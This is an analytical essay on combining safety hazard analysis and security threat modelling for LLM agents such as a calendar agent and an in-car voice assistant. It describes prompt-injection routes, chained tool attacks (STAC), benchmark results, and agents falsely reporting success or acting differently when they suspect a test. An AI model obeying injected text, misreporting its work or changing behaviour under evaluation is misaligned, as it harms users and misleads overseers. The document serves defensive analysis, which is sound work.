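The binding rules on exchange are minimal. Tonex, a training company, reports that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires "effective communication channels" between functional safety, cybersecurity and related groups. ISO's (2018) summary of the standard's second part describes the guidance on interaction with cybersecurity as informative, so companies do not have to follow it. A company could therefore set up a communication channel but share very little through it.

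VDA specifies that the safety analysis should be available before the security analysis starts, and that the security team should coordinate its results with the safety team. If the security team finds a hazard that is missing from the HARA, someone has to add it to the HARA. VDA gives the example of tampering that switches a safety-critical function on or off.

BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British code of practice, recommends that companies make competent security staff available for hazard analysis and not let secrecy keep relevant information from the safety team. It also recommends having enough people to update the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) without delaying security patches.

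BSI also explains why exchanging lists is not enough. A door that stays locked when its access system fails keeps attackers out but traps people in a fire, and each team could approve its own half of that design. Somebody has to compare the safeguards as well as the hazards, and have the authority to choose between conflicting safeguards.

Some methods specify how the two analyses exchange results. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes an approach by Bosch engineers that derives parts of TARA from the results of HARA. *SaSeVAL* (2021) applies HARA results to security testing. Testers use the safety concerns from HARA to select attacks that could violate a safety goal, then check whether the security controls prevent the violation. For the calendar agent, they would start from the rule that private details must not reach outsiders and look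 for attacks that break it.

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, send information in the other direction, from security to safety. Their method uses STRIDE, a list of six types of threat that security engineers use as prompts. The examples here apply it to the calendar agent:

| STRIDE type | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | An outsider sends an invitation in Bob's name |
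| Tampering | A participant changes an event's notes to show that Bob has accepted |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A colleague denies having moved a meeting, and no record exists |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads a log of event details |
| Denial of service | Thousands of invitations keep the agent busy |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider who may only send invitations gets the agent to read out the whole calendar |

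In SAHARA, as Chockalingam and colleagues describe it, analysts first perform HARA in the usual way and then use STRIDE to model the attacks. They rate each threat by its criticality and the resources and know-how it requires, and combine these ratings into a security level. Threats with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal, so analysts pass them to the safety analysis.

The handover depends on criticality alone, so a dangerous attack reaches the safety team even if it needs rare skills. The team doesn't have to agree first on how likely the attack is. This helps when analyzing language models, because estimates of how much effort a successful prompt injection takes may soon be out of date.

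*strideSEA* (2025) criticises SAHARA for being limited to the car industry, rating impact only qualitatively and not leading to recommended security controls. Johnson and Kelly add that the workshops take a lot of time and that every participant needs the right competence.

STRIDE fits prompt injection awkwardly. The hidden instructions in the invitation pass for the user's words, which resembles spoofing. They also give the sender powers the sender would not otherwise have, which is elevation of privilege, and the result is information disclosure. An analyst can still find the attack with STRIDE, but may file it under several headings.

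*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) supplements STRIDE, which may miss threats unique to language models. Its eight prompts for finding threats include prompt injection, hallucination, over-reliance and bias. Teams apply them to the parts of a system that involve the model and continue to use STRIDE for the whole system. Several of these problems can occur without an attacker, and Shostack has teams consider whether bad training data got there by accident or on purpose. The list therefore partly overlaps with a joint safety and security analysis, although it is meant for threat modelling.

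### Zones and safety functions in industrial plants

Industrial plants apply the separation to their equipment as well as their documents. Under IEC 61508, engineers identify safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, and develop them under stricter rules than ordinary control software. According to BSI, the standard requires adequate separation between safety-related code and other code on the same system. Engineers therefore need to consider whether an attacker could exploit a weakness in the other code to take over the computer that both share.

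IEC 62443 gives security engineers a way to separate a plant's safety system from its other equipment. They divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and control what may pass through the connections between zones, called conduits. Each zone has a target security level based on how capable an attacker it must withstand. If the safety system has its own zone with few conduits, the safety team can usually leave its analysis unchanged when the security team patches an office computer elsewhere in the plant.

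Other standards also cover how to coordinate safety and security. BSI points to clauses on the security of safety systems in IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries. Chockalingam and colleagues mention IEC 62859, which covers coordination in nuclear plants. Methods also move between industries. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) turns TARA results into network access rules and extends the approach from car makers' networks to energy storage.

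Zones limit the damage that a manipulated agent can do, but they do not prevent the manipulation. A conduit can restrict who sends data, in what format and to which machine. The malicious invitation satisfies all these restrictions because the calendar is supposed to accept invitations. Suppose a plant used a language model to summarise maintenance reports. Engineers could give it a one-way connection that let it receive data from the control system but send nothing back. An attacker who altered a report could still put a recommendation to open a valve into the summary, and an operator who trusted the summary might open it.

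The same problem arises in cars. BSI recommends separating safety-related devices from the entertainment system, but that system needs the car's speed to adjust the music volume. A one-way gateway can supply the speed without letting the entertainment system send anything to the brakes, but it doesn't restrict what a voice assistant says to the driver, who operates the pedals.

### An assistant that distracts the driver

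Suppose a car's voice assistant books restaurants by exchanging messages with outside agents. An attacker who controls one of these agents replies to a booking with hidden instructions. On the motorway, the assistant falsely announces that the engine is about to fail and keeps asking the driver questions. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) lists both among its examples of attacks. It explains that Google's Agent2Agent protocol authenticates a message's sender but not its content, and that the receiving model treats text from another agent the same as text from a person.

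These ratings are illustrative and do not come from a published analysis. A crash at this speed could cause severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2). Motorway driving is common (E4). Most drivers could ignore the voice and keep control of the car (C2). The ratings add up to 8, so the function needs ASIL B.

Now suppose the assistant answers the driver's doubts by citing an invented fault code and insisting that the driver stop at once in a live lane. If drivers can no longer be expected to avoid harm, controllability becomes C3, the sum rises to 9, and the function needs ASIL C. The hazard, the road and the likely injuries are unchanged, but the C2 rating relied on the driver's good judgement, and the attack now targets the driver.

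To know whether persuasion justifies C3, a car maker would need to test how many drivers obey a false instruction. *Agent2Agent Threats* gives reasons to take the hazard seriously. It cites research in which distraction from voice systems lasted up to 27 seconds after the interaction ended, long enough for a car at 100 kilometres an hour to travel 750 metres. The paper also argues that drivers, who are already under mental load, are more likely to confirm requests they would otherwise question.

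An attacker can also invalidate the exposure rating. A random malfunction coincides with a rare driving situation only by chance, so the rating for such a situation is low. But one attack in *Agent2Agent Threats* plants a rule in the assistant's memory, and the rule takes effect only above 25°C. A similar rule could take effect only on a mountain road in fog. A hazard rated S2, E2 and C3 has a sum of 7, which corresponds to ASIL A. If the attacker can choose the moment, E2 no longer describes the risk, and using E4 instead would give ASIL C.

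Neither team would easily reach this result alone. The safety team might consider only an assistant that falls silent or makes noise. The security team would know that an outsider can choose the assistant's words, but if it takes only the severity from HARA, it will give the mild and persuasive versions the same rating. The rating rises from B to C only if the security team reports what the attacker can make the assistant say and the safety team then reconsiders how the driver would respond.

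It is also unclear which analysis should cover the manipulated assistant. Analysts start HARA from malfunctions, but the assistant may be working exactly as its makers built it. VDA describes another analysis, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), for unsafe behaviour without a malfunction, and mentions AI-based assistance systems as a use for it. SOTIF analysts look for causes such as poor training data or misread sensors. The manipulated assistant could therefore fall under HARA, SOTIF or the security analysis, and each team might leave it to another.

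The in-car assistant's safeguards can also conflict. A security team might require the driver to confirm every action that an outside agent requests. The safety team might object because each confirmation gives the driver another question to answer at high speed. Holding messages from outside agents until the car has stopped would satisfy both teams but make the assistant less useful.

### AgentHeLLM

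*Agent2Agent Threats* also proposes AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants), a method for finding such attacks. It adapts TARA to language-model agents, because TARA was designed for predictable machines with well-defined interfaces.

The proposal first criticises existing threat lists, especially the list for AI agents by OWASP, a software security non-profit. It counts seven of the list's ten categories as methods of attack, two as consequences and one as a mix of both. An engineer checking for "tool misuse" therefore doesn't learn whether the result would be a privacy breach, a manipulated vehicle or a service that stops working. One method can also have many results. An attacker who plants false entries in an assistant's memory could use them to reveal the car's location, frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations. Because the list mixes methods and consequences,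 nobody can tell whether it includes all the methods or all the consequences.

The criticism is sound, and it also applies to STRIDE, which mixes attackers' actions, such as tampering, with results, such as information disclosure. STPA avoids this confusion because its hazard descriptions leave out causes.

AgentHeLLM therefore separates what an attack harms from how it works. Analysts first consider the possible victims: the driver and passengers, people whom an attacker can reach through the driver's accounts, other road users, and the companies behind the car. For the driver and passengers, there are seven groups of assets, inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

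| Asset | Example of an attack |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant bombards the driver with questions on the motorway |
| Mental and emotional well-being | The assistant falsely warns that the engine is about to fail |
| Privacy and personal data | A planted rule sends out the car's location |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Poisoned data leads to recommendations of unsafe routes |
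| Material and economic resources | A planted rule runs the heating at full power and drains the battery |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for $10,000 in the driver's name |

The psychiatrist's appointment resembles the medical appointment in Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, which involved no attacker. Most of the harms in the table could also happen by accident, so a safety team could use it as a list of losses.

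Analysts show how an attack works by drawing a graph whose nodes are actors and data sources. Actors, such as users and agents, can process information and act on it, while data sources, such as a calendar or a mailbox, only store it. The graph has four types of connection, in which an actor reads from a data source, writes to it, starts a conversation with another actor, or responds in an existing one.

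An attack then has two paths. The poison path carries the harmful content to the victim, and the trigger path causes the victim to take it in. In the calendar example, the attacker writes the invitation into the calendar, where it does nothing until the user asks for a change and the agent reads it. *Agent2Agent Threats* finds the same pattern in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email lay in the inbox until an ordinary request caused Copilot to retrieve it.

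A trigger path can itself be an attack. If the user rarely edits the calendar, the attacker could send an email asking to move a meeting, just to make the user open the calendar through the agent. The email contains no hidden instructions, so a security team that examined each message separately might find nothing wrong with it.

A free tool searches the graph for such combinations. Each step of an attack has a base weight, plus the weight of any trigger it needs. The attacker may first need to open a channel, since an outside agent can respond only after the victim's agent contacts it. After the attacker plants the content, something must cause the victim to read it. The main search looks for the poison path with the lowest total weight using A*, an algorithm that estimates the remaining weight to decide which path to extend next. Whenever a step needs a trigger, a second search finds the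 shortest chain of actions that would provide it. Treating triggers as ordinary steps would make attacks with dormant content look much harder than they are.

The tool's rankings show which routes exist and how long they are, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. It treats all connections as equally easy to exploit, although some models resist injected instructions better than others, and it assumes that the set of agents doesn't change while the system runs. It is unclear how the tool handles agents that check for new mail by themselves, because its description assigns this a cost of 1, while its list of limitations excludes periodic email checks.

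*Agent2Agent Threats* leaves empirical validation with production systems to future work. It does not compare AgentHeLLM with an ordinary TARA, so it provides no evidence that teams using AgentHeLLM find more attacks or build safer assistants. Its strength is its clear distinctions, which a team can adopt without the tool.

It also can't replace a safety analysis, because every path in it starts from an attacker. An assistant can make up a warning without being attacked, and that warning can distract a driver as much as an injected one. *Agent2Agent Threats* itself cites CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants from early 2026. In that test, even leading models consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks that required resolving an ambiguous request, and they often broke rules or made up information to satisfy the user.

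### Guidance on language models in cars and plants

The main standards are older than today's agents. The part of IEC 62443 on system security requirements dates from 2013, the second edition of ISO 26262 from 2018, and ISO/SAE 21434 from 2021. VDA's November 2025 guide includes AI models among the software engineers should analyse, but its chapters on HARA and TARA do not mention language models. A car maker that follows both chapters still has to decide for itself whether a persuasive assistant is a malfunction, an attack or a design limitation.

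VDA's advice on suppliers is more useful here, although it concerns ordinary components. In its example, a sensor works reliably up to 85°C, but the car maker installs it where the temperature can reach 100°C. The supplier's analysis was correct, and the car maker has to treat the difference as a new or modified risk. Similarly, a supplier may have tested a language model thoroughly as a chatbot. Only the car maker knows that the model will read messages from strangers and speak to someone who is driving, so the car maker has to analyse how this use differs from the tested one.

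## The case for relying on red teaming

A diagram can show that a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar agent and that the agent can send email, but not whether the agent will follow the invitation's instructions. Supporters of red teaming therefore want developers to find out by attacking the agent. They see a list of hazards as at most a guide to where to start.

### Why only attempts can settle it

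The best evidence for relying on red teaming is how differently agents behave in cases that look alike in a hazard analysis. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted instructions in the records that agents read while doing everyday tasks. The agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they had otherwise completed when the instructions were in the body of an email, and 24.3% when they were in a text message. A control structure would show both as the same arrow carrying information back to the agent.

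Models differ as much as channels do. In undisturbed conditions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.4% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 90.8%. When Lia and Dipta combined the planted instructions with three other kinds of disturbance, Gemini's rate fell to 27.5% and GPT-6 Astra's to 72.5%, although an analyst would have drawn the same box for either model in a hazard analysis.

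*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains why such differences are hard to foresee. Engineers can usually read the source code of ordinary software and trace a failure to a particular mistake, such as a badly set permission. They learn about a language model mostly by observing its inputs and outputs, and models often fail in ways that nobody predicted.

Attackers also respond to defences. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) told agents to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call before making it. This cut the attackers' success rate by up to 28.8%, more than any other defence did on the first attempt, but the advantage shrank sharply once the attackers adapted. A reviewer could not have told from reading the instruction how long that advantage would last.

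Many safeguards have never been tested this way. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. The safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack in only 278 of those cases.

### How a test runs

Suppose a company wants to test whether an outsider's invitation can make its calendar agent leak private events. The testers first choose a goal they can check, such as receiving the title of a medical appointment at an address they control. If their goal were only to make the agent misbehave, they would have to argue afterwards about what counted as success.

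Testers also decide what the attacker can see and do. An outsider can send invitations but can't read the calendar, while someone who has taken over the user's account can do much more. Li, He and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the tools, the data and the starting state, but not of the model's weights or its standing instructions. This assumption is reasonable before a release, when testers want to find weaknesses first. But the resulting success rate overstates what a stranger would achieve, and attackers without inside knowledge did substantially worse.

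An outsider whose first invitation fails can send another, and the chance of success rises sharply with repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

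Anthropic also let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5, this time as a browser agent. The success rate was only 8.0%, but Anthropic used different attacks and environments from Gray Swan and calculated the rate differently. Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number of attacks the model encountered, so an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts scores 1%, even though the appointment has leaked. Gray Swan counts an attacker as successful after one success, so its rate rises with the number of attempts.

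Testers can check success with a program that compares the databases before and after a run, as Lia and Dipta did, or have another language model judge the conversation. For the calendar agent, a program could search the outgoing mail. The agent's own report is unreliable because agents often report success after failing.

A test also has to last long enough to catch planted content that takes effect later. If testers send an invitation containing a planted instruction on Monday and stop after one request, they will miss an agent that stores the instruction in memory and follows it on Friday.

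Finally, the testers choose between attacking the model and attacking the deployed system. To test the model, they give it hostile text and watch which tool calls it makes. A test of the system also includes whatever surrounds the model, such as filters, permissions, approval steps and the mail server. Anthropic's browser figures show how much this changes the result:

| Model | Model alone | With the older safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
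|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.5 is almost six points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 when the models are tested alone. With the improved safeguards, the gap is half a point, so a company that could make only one improvement would have gained more from the safeguards than from the better model.

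### Attack success rates in 2026

Most published rates for 2026 come from system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for two later models, which Gray Swan tested. All of them concern prompt injection:

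| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
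| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but gave way to most of the persistent attackers in another, so a single number for a model means little. A calendar agent that calls three tools does not closely resemble either setting, and its developer would have to run a new test.

Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent. Attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios, and The Decoder describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 may not have that software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, shows results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports.

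Resistance to misuse by the user did not improve at the same time. In Anthropic's tests of agentic coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The calendar agent's developer could therefore move to a newer model and find that fewer invitations hijack the agent, but that it is more likely to send a user's threat to a colleague.

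Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5 for cyberattacks. However, a red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds nothing, there may still be one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, included this limitation in a list of red teaming's weaknesses that it drew up after a workshop in December 2024. The limitation also applies to the 129 browser scenarios.

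Old tests also stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with one another. An automated attacker can keep producing new attacks, whereas a fixed list mainly tests whether a model withstands attacks its developer already knows.

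Public competitions are another source of new attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a 2023 event at the hacker conference DEF CON as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. CSET sees public exercises as a way to reach a wider range of testers. Developers choose scenarios based on what they predict might go wrong, so a company's testers can overlook the same problems the company does.

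### Harmless steps that combine into harm

STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) shows that a test can look for harmful combinations of actions. This answers a common argument from supporters of hazard analysis, that tests examine parts while losses arise from combinations. In one of STAC's cases, a user asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because a copy exists, and then to clear out all archives to save space. Each request sounds like routine housekeeping, but the third deletes the only remaining copy.

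Li, He and colleagues automated the search for such chains. One language model proposes two to six tool calls, only the last of which is harmful. A second runs the calls in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding requests that would lead to every call except the last. The agent under test receives this exchange as if it had already happened, and a fourth model then has up to three turns to persuade it to make the final call. A fifth scores how harmless each request looks, how close the attacker is to the goal and how willing the agent is to help.

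The result was 483 cases in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Across eight agents, the attackers reached their goal in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for all but one agent.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the testers had written the early steps into the history and the agents never decided whether to take them. Li, He and colleagues reply that someone who controls an account could forge such a history. One of the agents was built on GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, so the rate may not hold for current models. The attacker was always the user, and the study leaves indirect injection to future work.

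The calendar agent could fail in the same way. Someone using the owner's account asks it to copy the week's appointments into the notes of one meeting, which looks like planning. Later they ask it to email the notes to everyone at that meeting, including an outsider.

An STPA analyst would already have listed this leak as an unsafe control action, but might not have thought of the route through the notes. The automated search can find hundreds of such routes, but it also starts from a list, because the first model receives one of ten failure types before it proposes anything.

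### Injection beside everyday trouble

In September 2026, Lia and Dipta published BACKDROP, a benchmark that tests prompt injection alongside disturbances that need no attacker. They took 618 tasks from a simulated world of nine apps and built several versions of each. One version has no disturbances, others have one kind, and one has every kind that fits the task. The user's request and the correct outcome stay the same, so any drop in performance comes from the disturbances. They tested sixteen models over 202,290 runs.

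Lia and Dipta use the word "hazards" for the four kinds of trouble, which STPA would call causes. The calendar examples below are illustrations, and the numbers are averages over the sixteen models. The third column shows the share of otherwise completed tasks that agents failed when they met only that kind of trouble. The last column shows how often agents acted on the text after reading it, with all four kinds of trouble present.

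| Trouble | Calendar example | Tasks lost | Acted on after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without authority asks for a change | The user wants a meeting at noon, and Bob writes that it should be at three | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| An error leaves it unclear whether a change took effect | The mail system reports an error although the message went out, and the agent sends it again | 21.8% | Does not apply |
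| A text asks for a change in an app outside the task | A note asks the agent to alter a travel booking as well | 19.3% | 23.9% |
| A record contains an injected instruction | An invitation tells the agent to cancel an unrelated meeting | 9.7% | 19.5% |

Requests from Bob, a real acquaintance, did the most damage, and injections did the least. The agents seem to have learned to be somewhat suspicious of instructions hidden in records, but they treated Bob's requests as legitimate even when they contradicted the user. They followed such requests about as often when money or passwords were at stake as when the change was reversible. A red team that tried only injections would have missed this problem, the largest one, and a safety team that considered only faults might have missed it too, because Bob is neither an attacker nor a faulty component.

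The benchmark also corrects the common error of counting an agent as having resisted an injection it never read. In the versions with every trouble present, the injected text reached the agent in only 56.0% of runs. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs, but that figure includes runs in which the agent never opened the record.

Collateral damage, which Lia and Dipta define as an irreversible effect outside the task, rose from 1.5% of runs in the undisturbed versions to 20.0% in the versions that combined all the disturbances. Requests to change other apps led to collateral damage in 25.2% of runs even without the other disturbances. False or exaggerated claims of success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, and again one disturbance, the request from someone without authority, accounted for nearly all of the rise. Such claims make the user a weaker safeguard, because a user who reads that the meeting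 is at noon, as requested, has no reason to check the calendar.

The evidence for true interactions is weaker than it first appears. Of the failures in the versions that combined all the troubles, 18.9% did not occur in any of the matching runs with a single trouble. Lia and Dipta treat this share as an upper bound because they can't always observe the underlying outcome. Chance could also inflate it. A model that follows a certain injection in one run out of five may happen to ignore it when it comes alone and follow it when it comes with other troubles, which would look like an interaction. Separately, the troubles lowered the pass rate by a total of 67.3 points, but together they lowered it by only 38.2, probably because they often made the same tasks fail.

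BACKDROP does not test whether an agent leaks the user's private information, which Lia and Dipta name as future work. An agent could pass every version and still tell Bob about the medical appointment. Test designers have to decide in advance which harms to look for, and this kind of leak would have been near the top of a short list of losses.

### The model and the system around it

Critics of red teaming accept that developers should attack their agents, but object to what they usually attack. Sinha and colleagues compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams in ordinary cybersecurity. All the AI papers describe attacks on an AI component, but none report agreeing on the rules, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its conventional software. None of the cybersecurity papers mention an attack on an AI component. Real attackers target whichever part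 of the system is weakest. Someone who wants access to the calendar might hide instructions for the agent in an invitation, but stealing a token for the mail server could be easier.

Sinha and colleagues add that secure components can interact in ways that make a system vulnerable, and that suitable controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. A model's success rate therefore doesn't show whether the whole system is secure. They want cybersecurity teams to add AI specialists and test the whole system.

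Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect how it behaves within an application and what its output does in the world. Testers who get a calendar agent to write something offensive, for example, learn little about whether users' private appointments are safe. Real attacks are also often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Red teaming began as a way of questioning plans, and Majumdar and colleagues object that companies now apply it to finished products. They propose seven stages of review, from the first idea to the system's retirement.

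System-level testing now exists. STAC and BACKDROP run real tool calls in simulated apps and record what changes, so they measure effects such as a deleted file or a redirected payment, whereas older tests measured the model's text. Anthropic's browser tests compare a model with and without its safeguards. Testing has also exposed a failure in how safeguards and models interact. Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards hand some requests to a fallback model, and *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations ran on that model. The handover worked as intended, but it sent those attacks to a model that failed to resist them.

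This reply answers the complaint about attacking only the model fairly well. It is a weaker answer to Sinha and colleagues' larger point, because a simulated world has no real mail server, stolen token or careless administrator, and none of these tests combine a conventional break-in with a manipulated model. The test results are also still only loosely linked to real harm, because a pass rate counts a wrong quantity and a redirected payment equally, and someone has to judge severity separately.

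Another doubt is whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's alignment audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5. These audits did not measure prompt injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, measured attack success rates will be too low.

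The critics' remedies would also bring red teaming closer to hazard analysis. Majumdar and colleagues want stakeholders to state what the system must never do in the first of their seven stages, which is close to how STPA begins. CSET suggests restricting what a model may do and then testing those limits, which requires someone to set them first. Some red teams already take their targets from an STPA-Sec analysis.

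Testers need such a list most when they can't fix what they find. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often removes an ordinary software flaw. If a red team shows that the calendar agent obeys instructions in hostile invitations, the developer may be unable to fix the model and can only limit what the agent reads, whom it may write to or what it may put in a message. Each limit makes the assistant less useful, and the developer can't tell from the attack success rate alone which limit is worth that loss.

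## Can a hazard model describe an agent that takes orders from its data?

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off. A faulty thermometer can make it heat a warm room, but no reading can give it a different target. STPA describes most controllers this way, with feedback updating the process model while the control algorithm stays the same unless it degrades or someone tampers with it.

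The calendar agent has no such division. The text that `list_events` returns can correct the agent's information about the week, but it can also give the agent a new task. STPA can represent the agent only if its list of causes includes feedback that changes the agent's goal.

### Where the goal is stored

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes an agent under outside influence with a few equations. The two main ones, for step n, are:

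- aₙ = Φ(cₙ)
- cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ)

The context c is all the text in front of the model, a is the agent's action, and ι is whatever text someone injects at that step. The model Φ turns a context into an action. ψ is the way the world combines the old context, the action and the injected text into the next context. The injector chooses ι but cannot predict exactly what next context will result.

For the calendar agent, c contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of every event. An injection does not change Φ, but the agent's task and process model are both in c, so anyone who can write into c may be able to change either. The attack has rewritten the "control algorithm" if that term means the rule the agent is currently following, but not if it means the model's weights.

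*Controllable AI* treats the injector as the controller and the AI as the system under control. The AI can still be a controller itself, just as a pilot controls an aircraft while taking orders from air traffic control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes AI as possibly both a controller and a controlled process. The calendar agent is unusual because a stranger can become its controller by sending an invitation.

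Developers try to stop an agent from taking orders from its data by tagging each piece of text with a role, such as "user" or "tool". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model should treat text from a tool as information and never as a command. STPA makes the same distinction between feedback and commands. The researchers used a model's internal activity to measure which role it assigned to a text, and found that the text's style mattered more than its tag. The model mostly treated tool output as user text when it sounded like a user, and attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. The separate arrows for feedback and commands in a control structure therefore show how the developer intended the model to treat its inputs, which may not be how it treats them.

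### Three attacks on the loop

Stuxnet, the worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, contained two different attacks, which Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed from its code. The first took over the plant's protection system, which shuts valves to isolate vibrating centrifuges and opens exhaust valves when the gas pressure gets too high. It worked as follows:

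1. The worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the legitimate program, the alarms and the operators' screens.
2. The legitimate program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.
3. The worm closed valves so that gas continued to flow into the centrifuges but could not get out.
4. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the worm also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors. Separate pressure controllers then took the rising pressure for normal and kept the exhaust valves shut.

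Leveson and Thomas's list of causes covers all of this. It includes faked feedback and equipment that responds as if it had received a command the controller never sent. The pressure controllers withheld a command because their process model was wrong, which is the most typical case in STPA.

The second attack fits less well with Leveson's account, in which a wrong process model led the controller to order more speed. According to Langner, the worm suspended the legitimate program and raised the speed itself, from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute. It did not replay old readings, and any screen would have shown the old speed only because no program was updating the figure. STPA also covers a hijacked controller, but the safeguard is different. Leveson's mechanical limiter would still have worked, but accurate readings would not have helped because the legitimate program was not running.

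Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, analysed Stuxnet with CAST, an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. They concluded that the plant's design had no step for verifying the results reported to its controllers. They also identified delayed reporting of results as a threat, which Stuxnet had not used. But they knew how the attack worked before they began, so their analysis is weak evidence that a design team would have anticipated it.

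When an invitation tells the calendar agent to send out the week's events, all the information in the control loop can be accurate. The invitation does contain that line, `list_events` returns it correctly, and the agent may have a correct picture of every meeting, but its task has changed. This fits several of the causes Leveson and Thomas list. An analyst could say that the agent misinterpreted correct information, that it received an unsafe command from another controller (if the outsider counts as one), or that an adversary introduced a flaw into its control algorithm. The choice affects the remedy, because the first description suggests labelling the text better and the second suggests limiting who can give the agent orders.

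In every jailbreak, the order comes through the proper channel from a person entitled to use it, and the rule for rejecting orders fails. The threat disguised as a line from a play relies on a false belief, but other jailbreaks contain no false claim and only add a string of characters that stops the model from refusing.

| Attack | What it corrupts | Standard STPA cause | Does STPA cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
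| Stuxnet's replayed readings | Feedback and the path of the commands | Faked feedback, and a command that the controller never sent | Yes |
| Instruction in an invitation | The agent's task, by way of feedback | Information taken for something else, or an unsafe command from another controller | Yes, if the analyst treats the calendar as a possible source of commands |
| Jailbreak by the user | The rule for refusing orders | An unsafe command from above, and a control algorithm that accepts it | Yes, if the analyst examines the user's commands too, but STPA does not explain why the refusal fails |

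### A deputy with two masters

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

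Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The compiler would have needed a token from the user to write the debugging output, and the user had none for the billing file.

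The calendar agent is a deputy in the same sense, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds three differences from Hardy's case. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and authority is spread over many people, agents and services. The malicious request also arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call to a program. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that the classic deputy is unclear about whom it serves, whereas the agent is unclear about what its user meant.

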